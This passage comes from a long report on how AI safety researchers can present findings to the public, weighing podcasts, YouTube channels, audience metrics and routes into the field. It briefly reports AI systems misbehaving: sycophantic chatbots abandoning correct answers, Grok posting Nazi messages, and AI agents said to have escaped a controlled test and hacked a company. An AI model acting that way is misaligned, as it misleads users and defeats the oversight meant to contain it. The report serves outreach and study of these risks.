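The *Odd Lots* hosts asked some questions that AXRP's host did not, including whether engineers paid by the hour would work slowly, which would make the tasks look longer and the AIs look better. Becker replied that METR pays a bonus for finishing faster than others. He also explained that a 50% success rate mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the AI nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails. A business that could tell the two apart could use the AI for the first group.

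The missing error range matters more here because *Odd Lots* compared individual models. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent doubling since the previous leader might have been noise. Becker told listeners to care more about the pace of progress than the 12 hours. But after the guests had left, one host remarked that there wasn't much difference between doubling every seven months and every four. The other objected that the growth was exponential, but nobody worked out the difference. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 at the slower rate and 64 at the faster one.

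In May, Cal Newport's show Deep Questions (2026) presented the chart as a record of focused work on programming tools, with little bearing on superintelligence. That is a fair warning about the choice of tasks, though METR has also found rapid growth in other areas, often from a much lower starting point. The same month, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* described alarm on social media over a new estimate of 16 hours and noted that it covered only software tasks at a 50% success rate.

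METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new version in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. This result bears on how far training on automatically checkable work helps with other work, a question Rein had left open in his interview with Filan. The article also gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven.

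### Choices for an invited researcher

The sycophancy team should first ask who listens and what they are likely to do with the result. METR makes its chart to warn people about AI that could escape human control, but Tracy Alloway, a host of *Odd Lots*, said she hardly ever heard anyone mention the safety purpose. She had seen a Reddit user respond to the chart by asking how to invest in OpenAI. Painter answered that if AI research is going to become automatic, everyone should know, including Wall Street. That position is reasonable, but a guest should decide on it before the recording. The sycophancy team could use AXRP to discuss why the new training works less well on hard questions. A general programme would be a better place to explain why a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, and might be some listeners' first contact with the field.

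The team also needs permission from employers and co-authors. Rein brought up his colleague's dissent by saying "I think it's fine for me to talk about this", which suggests that he was deciding as he spoke. Painter said that one of his opinions might be just a personal view. Guests from AI companies usually face tighter limits. It helps to agree beforehand which unpublished results and internal disagreements a guest may mention. Guests could have requested a cut during the three months Filan took to release the METR episode, but remarks on a livestream can't be cut before the audience hears them.

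How technical the guest should be depends on the host. For AXRP, the team should reread its appendices and bring a page of figures: the rate fell from 30% to 10% overall, but it was still 17% on hard questions that the model could reliably answer. For a general audience, the guest could describe one exchange in which the chatbot gives up a correct answer, then state those three figures slowly. Either way, the guest should ask to check the transcript. In a machine transcript of the *Odd Lots* episode, METR usually appears as "Meter" but sometimes as "Meta" or "Mita", and Claude's model name appears once as "Veribus 4.6".

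Many hosts also ask guests for their personal probability of catastrophe, and the answer can overshadow the research. David Duvenaud, a professor of computer science, has appeared on both AXRP and *Doom Debates*. AXRP's episode title names his work on sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could secretly undermine the people using it. *Doom Debates* advertises "Duvenaud's 85% P(Doom)", and it billed a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball as "90% vs. 0.01%". Such titles make the disagreement obvious, but they leave out what each person counts as doom, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that governments will act.

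A guest who gives a number should therefore state the event, the date and the assumptions behind it, and say how much the research changed it. For the sycophancy team, one study of chatbots may have changed it very little. Declining to answer is also reasonable, though a debate host may treat it as evasion. Shapira also makes critical episodes about people who turn down an invitation to the show.

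### Whether *Doom Debates* changes minds

*Doom Debates* spends $150,000 a year on production, including the producer's $120,000 salary. Shapira takes no pay. With 240,000 hours of YouTube viewing a year, that comes to about 63 cents per hour, or a cent per minute, without counting podcast listeners or Shapira's own time. Viewers have donated just over $200,000 since the show began in 2024, but one of them gave $150,000. A few people evidently value the programme highly, but it might struggle if its largest donor left.

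Shapira's (2026) report on the show's progress includes a segment called "Changing Minds, Including Destiny's" and links to an episode in which Destiny, a political commentator with a large online following, raises his P(doom). This is better evidence of persuasion than a view count, because a named person raised his estimate in public. It can't show that the change lasted, that viewers raised theirs, or that anyone acted differently.

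The choice of examples can also mislead. Suppose each of 60 guests gives an estimate at the start and end of their episode, and ten change it at random, five upwards and five downwards. A highlights segment could show only the five increases and make a programme with no average effect look persuasive. Shapira wants viewers to see superintelligence as an imminent danger, so he has more reason to remember the increases. He could address this by asking every guest the same question before the episode, afterwards and six months later, and publishing all the answers.

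The effect on viewers needs a separate test. Shapira could send an episode to a random half of his newsletter subscribers a week early, then ask both halves the same questions before releasing it to everyone. The questions should cover more than P(doom), because Shapira says that most people already report worrying about extinction from AI when surveyed, but lack urgency. By that standard, the show succeeds when a viewer who was already worried writes to a politician or changes jobs, even if their P(doom) doesn't change.

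## Making videos for a wide audience and counting their cost

People usually choose a podcast because they already like its subject or host, but YouTube recommends videos to people who never searched for them, so a video can reach viewers who know nothing about AI safety. An exchange with the sycophancy team's chatbot would make a good scene in one. But a polished video can cost more than $100,000, and its makers may never learn what viewers did after watching it.

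80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025 and has described the channel's methods and spending in detail. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents it. The first video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which a race between AI developers may end in human extinction. The next video was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi* recounts how Grok suddenly began posting Nazi and sexually harassing messages on X and calling itself MechaHitler.

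### From a subject to a finished video

The AI 2027 video took about nine weeks to make and the MechaHitler video about 11. The team starts by looking for a story that can convey technical points, rather than a concept to explain. Choosing and developing the idea took up to three weeks for MechaHitler but very little time for AI 2027, because the scenario already had a plot. Writing takes three to four weeks. A hired crew then films for about three days in a rented studio, and editing lasts more than a month. Colleagues can leave over 200 comments in one round of edits.

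Scripts are the main bottleneck, according to 80,000 Hours. A script needs sound research, a strong opening, a plot, and places where a technical explanation can interrupt the plot without losing the audience. The team kept rewriting both scripts until the last minute, so it had to film more and record new voiceovers.

Technical advisers comment on the script and approve the video before its release. This is probably the best role for the sycophancy team, whose members could spend five hours on somebody else's script but can't spare the roughly 450 hours of staff time that an AI in Context video takes. If a scriptwriter claims that the new training cured sycophancy, an adviser can correct it by changing one sentence, while the same correction after filming might need a studio.

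Work on a video's title and thumbnail (the picture people see before clicking) continues after release. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes dozens of versions per video, most of them made after launch. YouTube shows different versions to different people, and the team runs each test for about six hours because results at three hours often change. The team once tested thumbnails in advance with paid advertisements, but the results didn't predict which would do well. Large text and graphs tend to succeed, and the presenter's face helps only sometimes.

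These tests select whatever attracts viewers, accurate or not. "Your chatbot is lying to you" would probably beat "Chatbots often give up correct answers", although the sycophancy team never tested for lying. An adviser should therefore ask to see the script and all the titles, including any the producers add later.

### What the first two videos achieved

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
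| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the AI 2027 video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. A commenter on the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, counted 178,000 by the third day. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views.

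Dividing hours by views gives an average of a little over nine minutes per view for both videos, so the MechaHitler video cost more per hour mainly because fewer people opened it. The team isn't sure why the AI 2027 video got more views, but points to its emotional ending, the novelty of the channel, and how often people shared it in group chats. The subject probably helped too, since videos about AI 2027 by the BBC and another YouTuber also did far better than usual for their channels. A team covering a different subject therefore can't count on similar numbers.

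According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his review, Matt Reardon criticised the AI 2027 video mainly for not making an argument. A scenario can help people imagine a danger without giving them a reason to think it likely. Some of the video's commenters objected that language models only predict text and can't become superintelligent. A viewer who had learned only the plot would have little to say in reply. Reardon thought the MechaHitler video did better, perhaps because it describes something that happened.

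The channel's third video, released in 2026, addresses this weakness. The team wanted to present at least one complete argument for worrying about loss of control, so it adapted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video includes people with other views of the book, such as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. 80,000 Hours names two technical advisers, Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen, and says where it disagrees with the book. One early viewer thought the video might be too technical for a general audience, and another couldn't follow why the AI in the story behaved as it did.

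A small experiment offers some support for starting with a story. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had changed their level of concern. A score of 1 meant slightly more concerned and 3 meant much more concerned. Readers of a story about people gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88, and readers of an explanation of instrumental convergence averaged 1.24. But the differences between the four texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

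Wilson's finding that 79% of readers became more concerned is weaker than it looks. Participants judged how much their own concern had changed after about three minutes, and they could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option for "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Field's similar experiment with AI researchers found no significant effect.

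80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It also hadn't decided what viewers should do after watching. When a reader asked how the team would judge its success, the team replied that it had not settled on a final measure and that this was its biggest open question. For the third video, it built a web page directing viewers to further reading, training or opportunities. The team could count visits to that page, but many visitors might have found the same material anyway.

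A small trial would cost little compared with a video. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 participants, or $1.57 each for three minutes. At that rate, showing someone a half-hour video would cost about $16. The team could show it to 200 people, show 200 others an unrelated video, and question all of them a month later. This would cost about $6,300, or 4% of what the AI 2027 video cost, plus the cost of the follow-up. People paid to watch may pay more attention than people at home, so the trial would probably overestimate the effect. A result near zero would therefore be strong evidence that the video has little effect.

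### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Funders who want to compare channels need a common unit. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed one, naming their project after an organisation that publishes estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. Their formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Multiplying the first three terms gives the total time people spent watching. A 30-minute video with 1,000 views, of which people watch a third on average, has 10,000 viewer-minutes. The other terms are judgements:

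- **Qa, the quality of the audience.** A person chosen at random from the world's population scores 1. People with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers, score higher. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10.
- **Qf, the fidelity of the message.** This combines how important a message is with how well the video conveys it. An average video by Robert Miles, a British explainer of AI safety, scores 1. If one minute of Miles is worth four minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.25.
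- **Qm, the alignment of the message.** This runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the scorer's own aims. If someone most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, a video with that message scores 1. A call to pause AI might score 0.5, and a call to build it as fast as possible −1.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes. They put its cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought 31.6 minutes. Miles's audience scored 12, his videos score 1 for fidelity by definition, and his message also scored 1. Multiplying these together gives 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 380 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

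They concluded that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising would buy about 8. An advertisement during the Super Bowl, the American football final, would also buy about 8, or 24 adjusted minutes if its mostly American audience scored 3. The figures for these alternatives exclude the cost of making the video.

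Miles then corrected the inputs. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes watched on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. With those figures and the same quality scores, the estimate rises from 380 to about 5,700 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

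Both figures are partly defensible. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which the lower figure leaves out. Some of the grants also paid for projects other than videos. If the cost stays at $1 million and the total includes Computerphile, the score is about 1,700, but then the cost should also include Computerphile's production costs. The estimate for the field's best-known channel can change by a factor of 15 even if the quality scores stay the same.

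Income from advertising causes a different problem. Abramovitch and Chen subtract it from a channel's costs, because it shows that people want the content and reduces the need for donations. They estimated that *The Cognitive Revolution* had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, leaving $250,000. The subtraction therefore triples its score per dollar. If the show had earned $700,000, the subtraction would have multiplied the score by 15, although viewers would have learned no more from the show. A show that breaks even can't be scored at all, because its net cost is zero and the score is divided by that cost.

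### Michaël Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi runs a YouTube interview channel, *The Inside View*, and posts short clips about AI on TikTok, mostly taken from other people's interviews. In comments on the post, Trazzi argued that the clips deserved a score of 389 per dollar instead of 18. Trazzi called both figures quality-adjusted, but later treated the 18 as plain viewing time, which fits the other numbers better. The two sides disagreed about three inputs:

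| | Abramovitch and Chen | Trazzi |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | Too low by a factor of about ten | 4.15 million by 10 September 2025 |
| Cost | $26,000 for 13 weeks | $8,000 for four weeks funded by a grant |
| Overall quality score | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The viewing time figure was clearly wrong. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for minutes watched but received only view counts, so the minutes were an estimate. With the corrected time and the $26,000 cost, the clips get 160 minutes of viewing per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

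Abramovitch has the stronger case on cost. Trazzi had made clips for 13 weeks, and other creators' unpaid time also counted as a cost. If unpaid time didn't count, people could raise their scores by working without pay for a while, and a funder who later had to pay them would get much less per dollar than expected from the score.

The result depends most on the quality score. A score of 0.1 reduces 160 to 16, about a tenth of the lower end of the range for good channels. Trazzi's score of 1.0 would put the clips within that range. Abramovitch thought that short extracts conveyed a message poorly and that people on TikTok were a less valuable audience. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute, and that 61% of the audience was over 35. The most popular clip had 1.4 million views, 15.5% of which lasted to the end.

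But an older audience isn't necessarily better for Abramovitch's purpose. He would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than an established property developer in Miami, because the student might become a safety researcher. Somebody who wants voters to support regulation could reasonably prefer Trazzi's audience. The disagreement is partly about what the videos are for, which better viewing data can't resolve.

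Trazzi also questioned the score of 12 for Miles's audience. Abramovitch had asked roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. Some said his videos had led them into the field. However, Abramovitch met about 46 of them at two gatherings in San Francisco, and Miles had been almost the only such YouTuber for years. Their answers show that he is well known among people already close to AI safety, but not what share of his viewers ever joined them.

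Trazzi thought the estimated viewing times for podcasts were too high. The original calculation assumed that people watched a third of each video, but Trazzi's most viewed podcast episodes averaged 12%. If that is typical, the estimates for podcasts are almost three times the true viewing time. Abramovitch and Chen replied that they had used creators' own data whenever they could get it, so the assumption affected only the channels that hadn't sent any. A third seems about right for scripted videos, since AI in Context's two averaged 29% and 35%.

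### Whether minutes are the right thing to count

Several commenters doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches is worth as much as the first. One ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, while Miles got 7. Abramovitch agreed that extra minutes are worth less, but thought their value declined slowly. He would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. In his experience, people who make a major career change have often engaged with the ideas for one to three years first.

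Advertising prices offer some outside evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. But Spartz estimates that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. If a long view lasts ten minutes and a short one lasts one, advertisers pay between a tenth as much and the same amount per minute for the clip. Advertisers care about sales, though, and a viewer might remember an idea from a clip without buying anything.

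Trazzi would rather count what people do. The creator Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Rational Animations, a much larger channel, worked with the same campaign group as Siliconversations but produced fewer emails. The Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, which probably explains much of the difference.

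Actions differ in value, and the easiest ones would dominate a simple count. Sending an email takes a minute, while an engineer may need a week to add a sycophancy test before a product's release. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments, but he used viewing time as a substitute because he could measure it.

The quality scores could at least be based on more than one person's judgement. A funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, describes a plan to hold eight viewing sessions in Berkeley with ten people each and have trained raters score transcripts and comments. This could show whether viewers understand a video and whether independent raters agree on its fidelity. It would be less useful for scoring audiences, because people who attend sessions in Berkeley are unlikely to resemble TikTok users.

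80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website, a wide range that reflects its uncertainty. Viewers are less likely than readers to belong to its target audience and probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the website.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
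| Cost per reading-hour equivalent, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per reading-hour equivalent, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

The 1.4 million hours people spent on the AI 2027 video were worth about 467,000 hours of reading by the most generous estimate and under 4,700 by the least generous. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, while the two videos' costs per viewing hour differ by a factor of less than four. If an hour of the MechaHitler video were worth 1/30 of a reading hour and an hour of the AI 2027 video only 1/300, the MechaHitler video would be the better buy, at about $12 per equivalent reading hour against $33.

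The team says that even with its most pessimistic weight, the first video is cheaper than many programmes the team considers worthwhile. That is a reason for 80,000 Hours to continue if the true weight lies within the team's range, which nobody has tested.

### Explainers, clips and news

Robert Miles usually talks directly to the camera. Many of his viewers come from Computerphile and enjoy technical puzzles, so he can spend several minutes on one mechanism. The sycophancy team could use a video like this to explain how training can produce sycophancy. The audience would be small by YouTube's standards, but a larger share of it would be able to read the paper afterwards.

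Rational Animations has a team that makes animated films on similar subjects. It told Abramovitch and Chen that it had spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the other channels they examined combined. It had the most views on their list but came eighth in viewing time per dollar, both before and after adjusting for quality. Animation can show processes that a camera can't film, such as a model's internal representation of an answer. But a correction may be expensive once the animators have drawn the scene, so a result that could still change is a poor choice for this format.

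A short clip is the cheapest to make and leaves the least room for caveats. In 40 seconds, the sycophancy team could show somebody disputing a chatbot's correct answer about painkillers and alcohol, and the chatbot giving in. The clip could also mention the overall improvement, but it would hardly have time to explain the weaker result on hard questions. The team could end with "the problem isn't solved" and link to a longer explanation, though few people will follow the link.

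News articles reach people who would never open a video about AI. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public through the press, estimated in the same comments that its work had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. The group also surveyed readers, and on average 22% of them began to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. Measuring changes in belief is more useful than counting views. But the reading time estimate depends on newspapers' circulation figures, which the founder thinks may be too high, and many people who receive a newspaper never read a particular article.

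A research team can use any of these formats without starting its own channel. One commenter suggested persuading established YouTubers to cover a subject, and thought this could cost less per video. The sycophancy team could send several YouTubers a one-page summary, a recorded example and an offer to check the script.

### The rise in attention in September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly, and that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

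More than 170 million views followed, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned the resignation on Instagram, and a celebrity news site asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Some newcomers were frightened. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, an AI safety writer whom Shapira (2026) interviewed that autumn, had published a note to them called "Welcome, and also I'm sorry".

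Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024 and February 2026 but drew nothing like this response. The timing probably mattered. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and many Americans already resented data centres being built. Coxon also had help from friends and AI safety advocates. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile carried by Hindustan Times, reports that he decided to leave on his own and then asked them for advice. They quickly spread his message, and critics accused them of coordinating a campaign for regulation.

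The episode also shows a weakness in counting minutes. If each view of Coxon's post lasted ten seconds, people spent about 470,000 hours on it, compared with 1.4 million hours on the AI 2027 video by the end of 2025. Before any adjustment for quality, the video would score about three times as high as the post, although the post had a much more visible effect on politics. Adding the time people spent on the television coverage would help, but most of the post's importance came from who wrote it and when.

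Polls show that AI became a more important issue to Americans, from a low starting point. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. The Argument, an online magazine, found before September that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought it could cause human extinction but didn't treat it as an important issue. After the resignation, the pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recorded that it then ranked 22nd, about level with crime.

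Opinions about whether AI is harmful moved much less. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but with 1,277 respondents a three-point rise could easily be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Many people seem to have paid more attention to a worry they already had.

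In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), from around the start of October, half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but nearly three-quarters were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods, and about as many about energy prices.

Little of this attention was about technical research. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and his post reported no experiment. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of concerns. Alignment research mostly addresses the less common worry, harm by autonomous AI. The CBS News poll also found that people who expected AI to take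 jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. None of these polls asked whether people had heard of safety research or wanted to learn about it.

The best sign of interest in the research itself came from a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who thought most of the senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and "chain of thought monitoring" (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct) and already knew the details of several incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved.

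This is one enthusiastic person's impression of a few politicians, and the senators could have learned the terms from news about the summer's hacking incident. But METR and Apollo had relevant results ready when the senators wanted to know how AI agents go wrong. The sycophancy team can't plan for a resignation or an accident, but it can prepare a plain-language summary, a short demonstration and a list of the result's limits, so that a reporter or senator's assistant who calls after one gets an accurate answer the same day.

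## Turning an audience into researchers

A viewer who decides to work on such problems after seeing the sycophancy result in a video may be years away from doing research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and spoke at the Senate hearing, started in 2015, when somebody handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree in machine learning and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant. He joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment (where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals), and founded Apollo.

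Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected this story and several others. In most of them, a book, a website or a friend introduces the person to AI safety, but meeting people leads them further into the field. Adam, for example, had known from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group and made most of his close friends there. At the group's retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He then did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. Asya chose people whose work seemed valuable, so the stories show how recruitment can work but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

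The table gives the usual steps. Many people skip one or take two at once.

| Step | What seems to move people on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Friends, careers advice, books and articles | Surveys of people who stayed |
| Reading | A few authors, 80,000 Hours, a study group | The same surveys |
| Course | Teaching, structure and other participants | Participants' own ratings |
| Fellowship | Earlier work and references from safety researchers | One fellowship's selection records |
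| Job | Having worked with someone the employer trusts | Interviews with employers |

People with a suitable background can go faster than Hobbhahn did. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting.

### What people in the field credit

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023. It has published no later round. The 2023 results cover 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving asked them an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their career path, so they could name a programme, a book, a partner or curiosity.

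| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Asya reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so it had an interest in the answer, and some respondents may have received a grant or hoped for one. The open question helps, because respondents couldn't tick the funder's programmes on a list. But the team also chose whom to ask. If it finds promising people through the university groups it funds, its survey results will tend to show that university groups matter.

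The ranking also favours older programmes. MATS was a year or two old in 2023, so most respondents had chosen their careers before they could have joined it. Videos had a similar disadvantage because AI in Context didn't exist yet. No video channel, podcast or machine-learning conference appears among the common answers, though some people who named 80,000 Hours may have meant its podcast.

Writing did better than the table suggests. Six authors on the longer list, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, received 101 mentions in total, more than university groups received, although one person could name several authors.

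### First contact and strongest influence

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey instead asked where people had first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts were the most common answer at 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 15.8%. LessWrong had fallen from 39.1% in 2014 to single digits. These figures describe how people find effective altruism, not AI safety, and someone can find alignment research on LessWrong and make a career of it without ever taking an interest in effective altruism. LessWrong's share could also have fallen because other routes grew.

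How a survey reaches people also affects its results. When the analysts removed respondents who had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

The same survey asked which factors had been important for getting involved, and people could choose several. This time 80,000 Hours came first with 59.2%, ahead of personal contacts with 45%. An invented group of 100 researchers shows how the two questions can produce different rankings:

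| Channel | First heard of AI safety there | Ever encountered it | Call it a top influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 45 | 60 | 10 |
| Friend | 35 | 70 | 40 |
| University group | 20 | 75 | 55 |

Videos rank first for introducing people to AI safety but last for influence, while university groups rank last for introductions and first for influence. Each person has only one first contact but can have several later influences, and the groups work mostly with people who have already heard of AI safety elsewhere.

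Neither ranking shows how many people became researchers who otherwise would not have. Suppose that without the videos, 30 of the 45 people who started with them would have heard of AI safety some other way and still become researchers, and that 40 of the 55 who credit a university group would have become researchers without it. Videos and groups would then each have added 15 researchers. A funder who used only one of the two questions would badly undervalue either the videos or the groups.

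In the survey, 61% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact had been important, compared with 27% of less engaged respondents. The gap was small for 80,000 Hours, at 62% and 56% respectively. Knowing people may help newcomers stay, but people who stay also meet more people, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference personal contact caused.

### Careers that began with a video, a podcast or a LinkedIn post

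Robert Miles probably has the strongest claim to have started AI safety careers through videos. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, surveyed anyone interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a former member of the group estimates that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. The survey didn't record where people had come from, so the estimate is based on when their answers arrived. It also counts people who were interested in AI safety, whether or not they went on to work in it.

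The evidence about careers is much thinner, and it leaves out viewers who lost interest. When Abramovitch and Chen compared AI safety YouTubers, three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Miles. Michaël Trazzi has met quite a few people, some from MATS or safety organisations, who say they discovered AI safety through his interviews.

Podcasts can provide a first contact. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 136 people said they had first heard of the movement on a podcast, and about half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, which covers many subjects. A specialist programme such as AXRP probably matters more later, when listeners are choosing a problem to work on.

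On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee published a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, urging people who had lost technology jobs to consider AI safety. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that 27 people booked a call within a day. A small grant from BlueDot then paid to advertise the post for 12 days. By the end of that period, LinkedIn had displayed the post about 118,000 times, and the article it promoted had 2,200 views.

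The author wrote up the results after about 11 of the 27 calls. The author had expected callers to have read about AI safety and to want help choosing a programme, but many needed an introduction to the field. Some had worked in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with harmful content, and thought AI safety meant much the same thing. Lists of resources and job boards confused even experienced engineers.

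By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot courses and credited the post. One programme manager had won a place on a security residency, and another candidate had reached late-stage interviews for an operations job. These results are encouraging for one post, but the author had no comparison group and hadn't used links to track where readers went. People who have just lost their jobs are also unusually willing to consider a new career.

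The former member of AI Safety Support recalled similar confusion in the 2021 survey, where somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed. Outreach can therefore attract people and still fail if they don't find the help available to them. The sycophancy team could end its talks and videos by recommending one introductory course instead of a long list, with a different link for each channel to count how many people follow it.

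### What a course adds

A newcomer who wants to do technical work usually needs machine-learning skills next. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches programmers to examine models' internal workings, train them with rewards and test them for dangerous behaviour. It wants applicants who already know something about the field, so it advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and through its own mailing list. Its account of recruitment doesn't include the number of participants who came through each channel. Eight of the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026 came from AI safety work or another fellowship, so someone who has just watched their first AI safety video is unlikely to go straight to ARENA.

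Participants said they would have needed an average of 9.6 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught them in four. Most of them could apparently have learned the material without the program, though more slowly. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn it at all.

Skills aren't always the benefit that ARENA participants mention most. When ARENA asked participants in its September 2025 course about the most valuable thing they gained, personal connections had 14 mentions, confidence 13 and skills 11. In the latest course, skills had 18 mentions and connections 12. Only 26 people answered each time, so the change could easily be chance.

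Six participants in the latest course had offers of full-time AI safety jobs, but all six had accepted or received them before it began. In spring 2025, ARENA found that most of the eight people with offers had also held them from the start. Two people in the latest course entered hiring processes because they were in ARENA's London office, which is better evidence of the course's effect. Other effects may take longer to appear. According to ARENA (2025), its alumni have gone on to MATS and other fellowships, and to jobs at Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

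### Winning a fellowship and a job

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For summer 2026 it used a central selection process for the first time. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and the fellowship then scored the rest on research, technical and personal skills. Those with high scores applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

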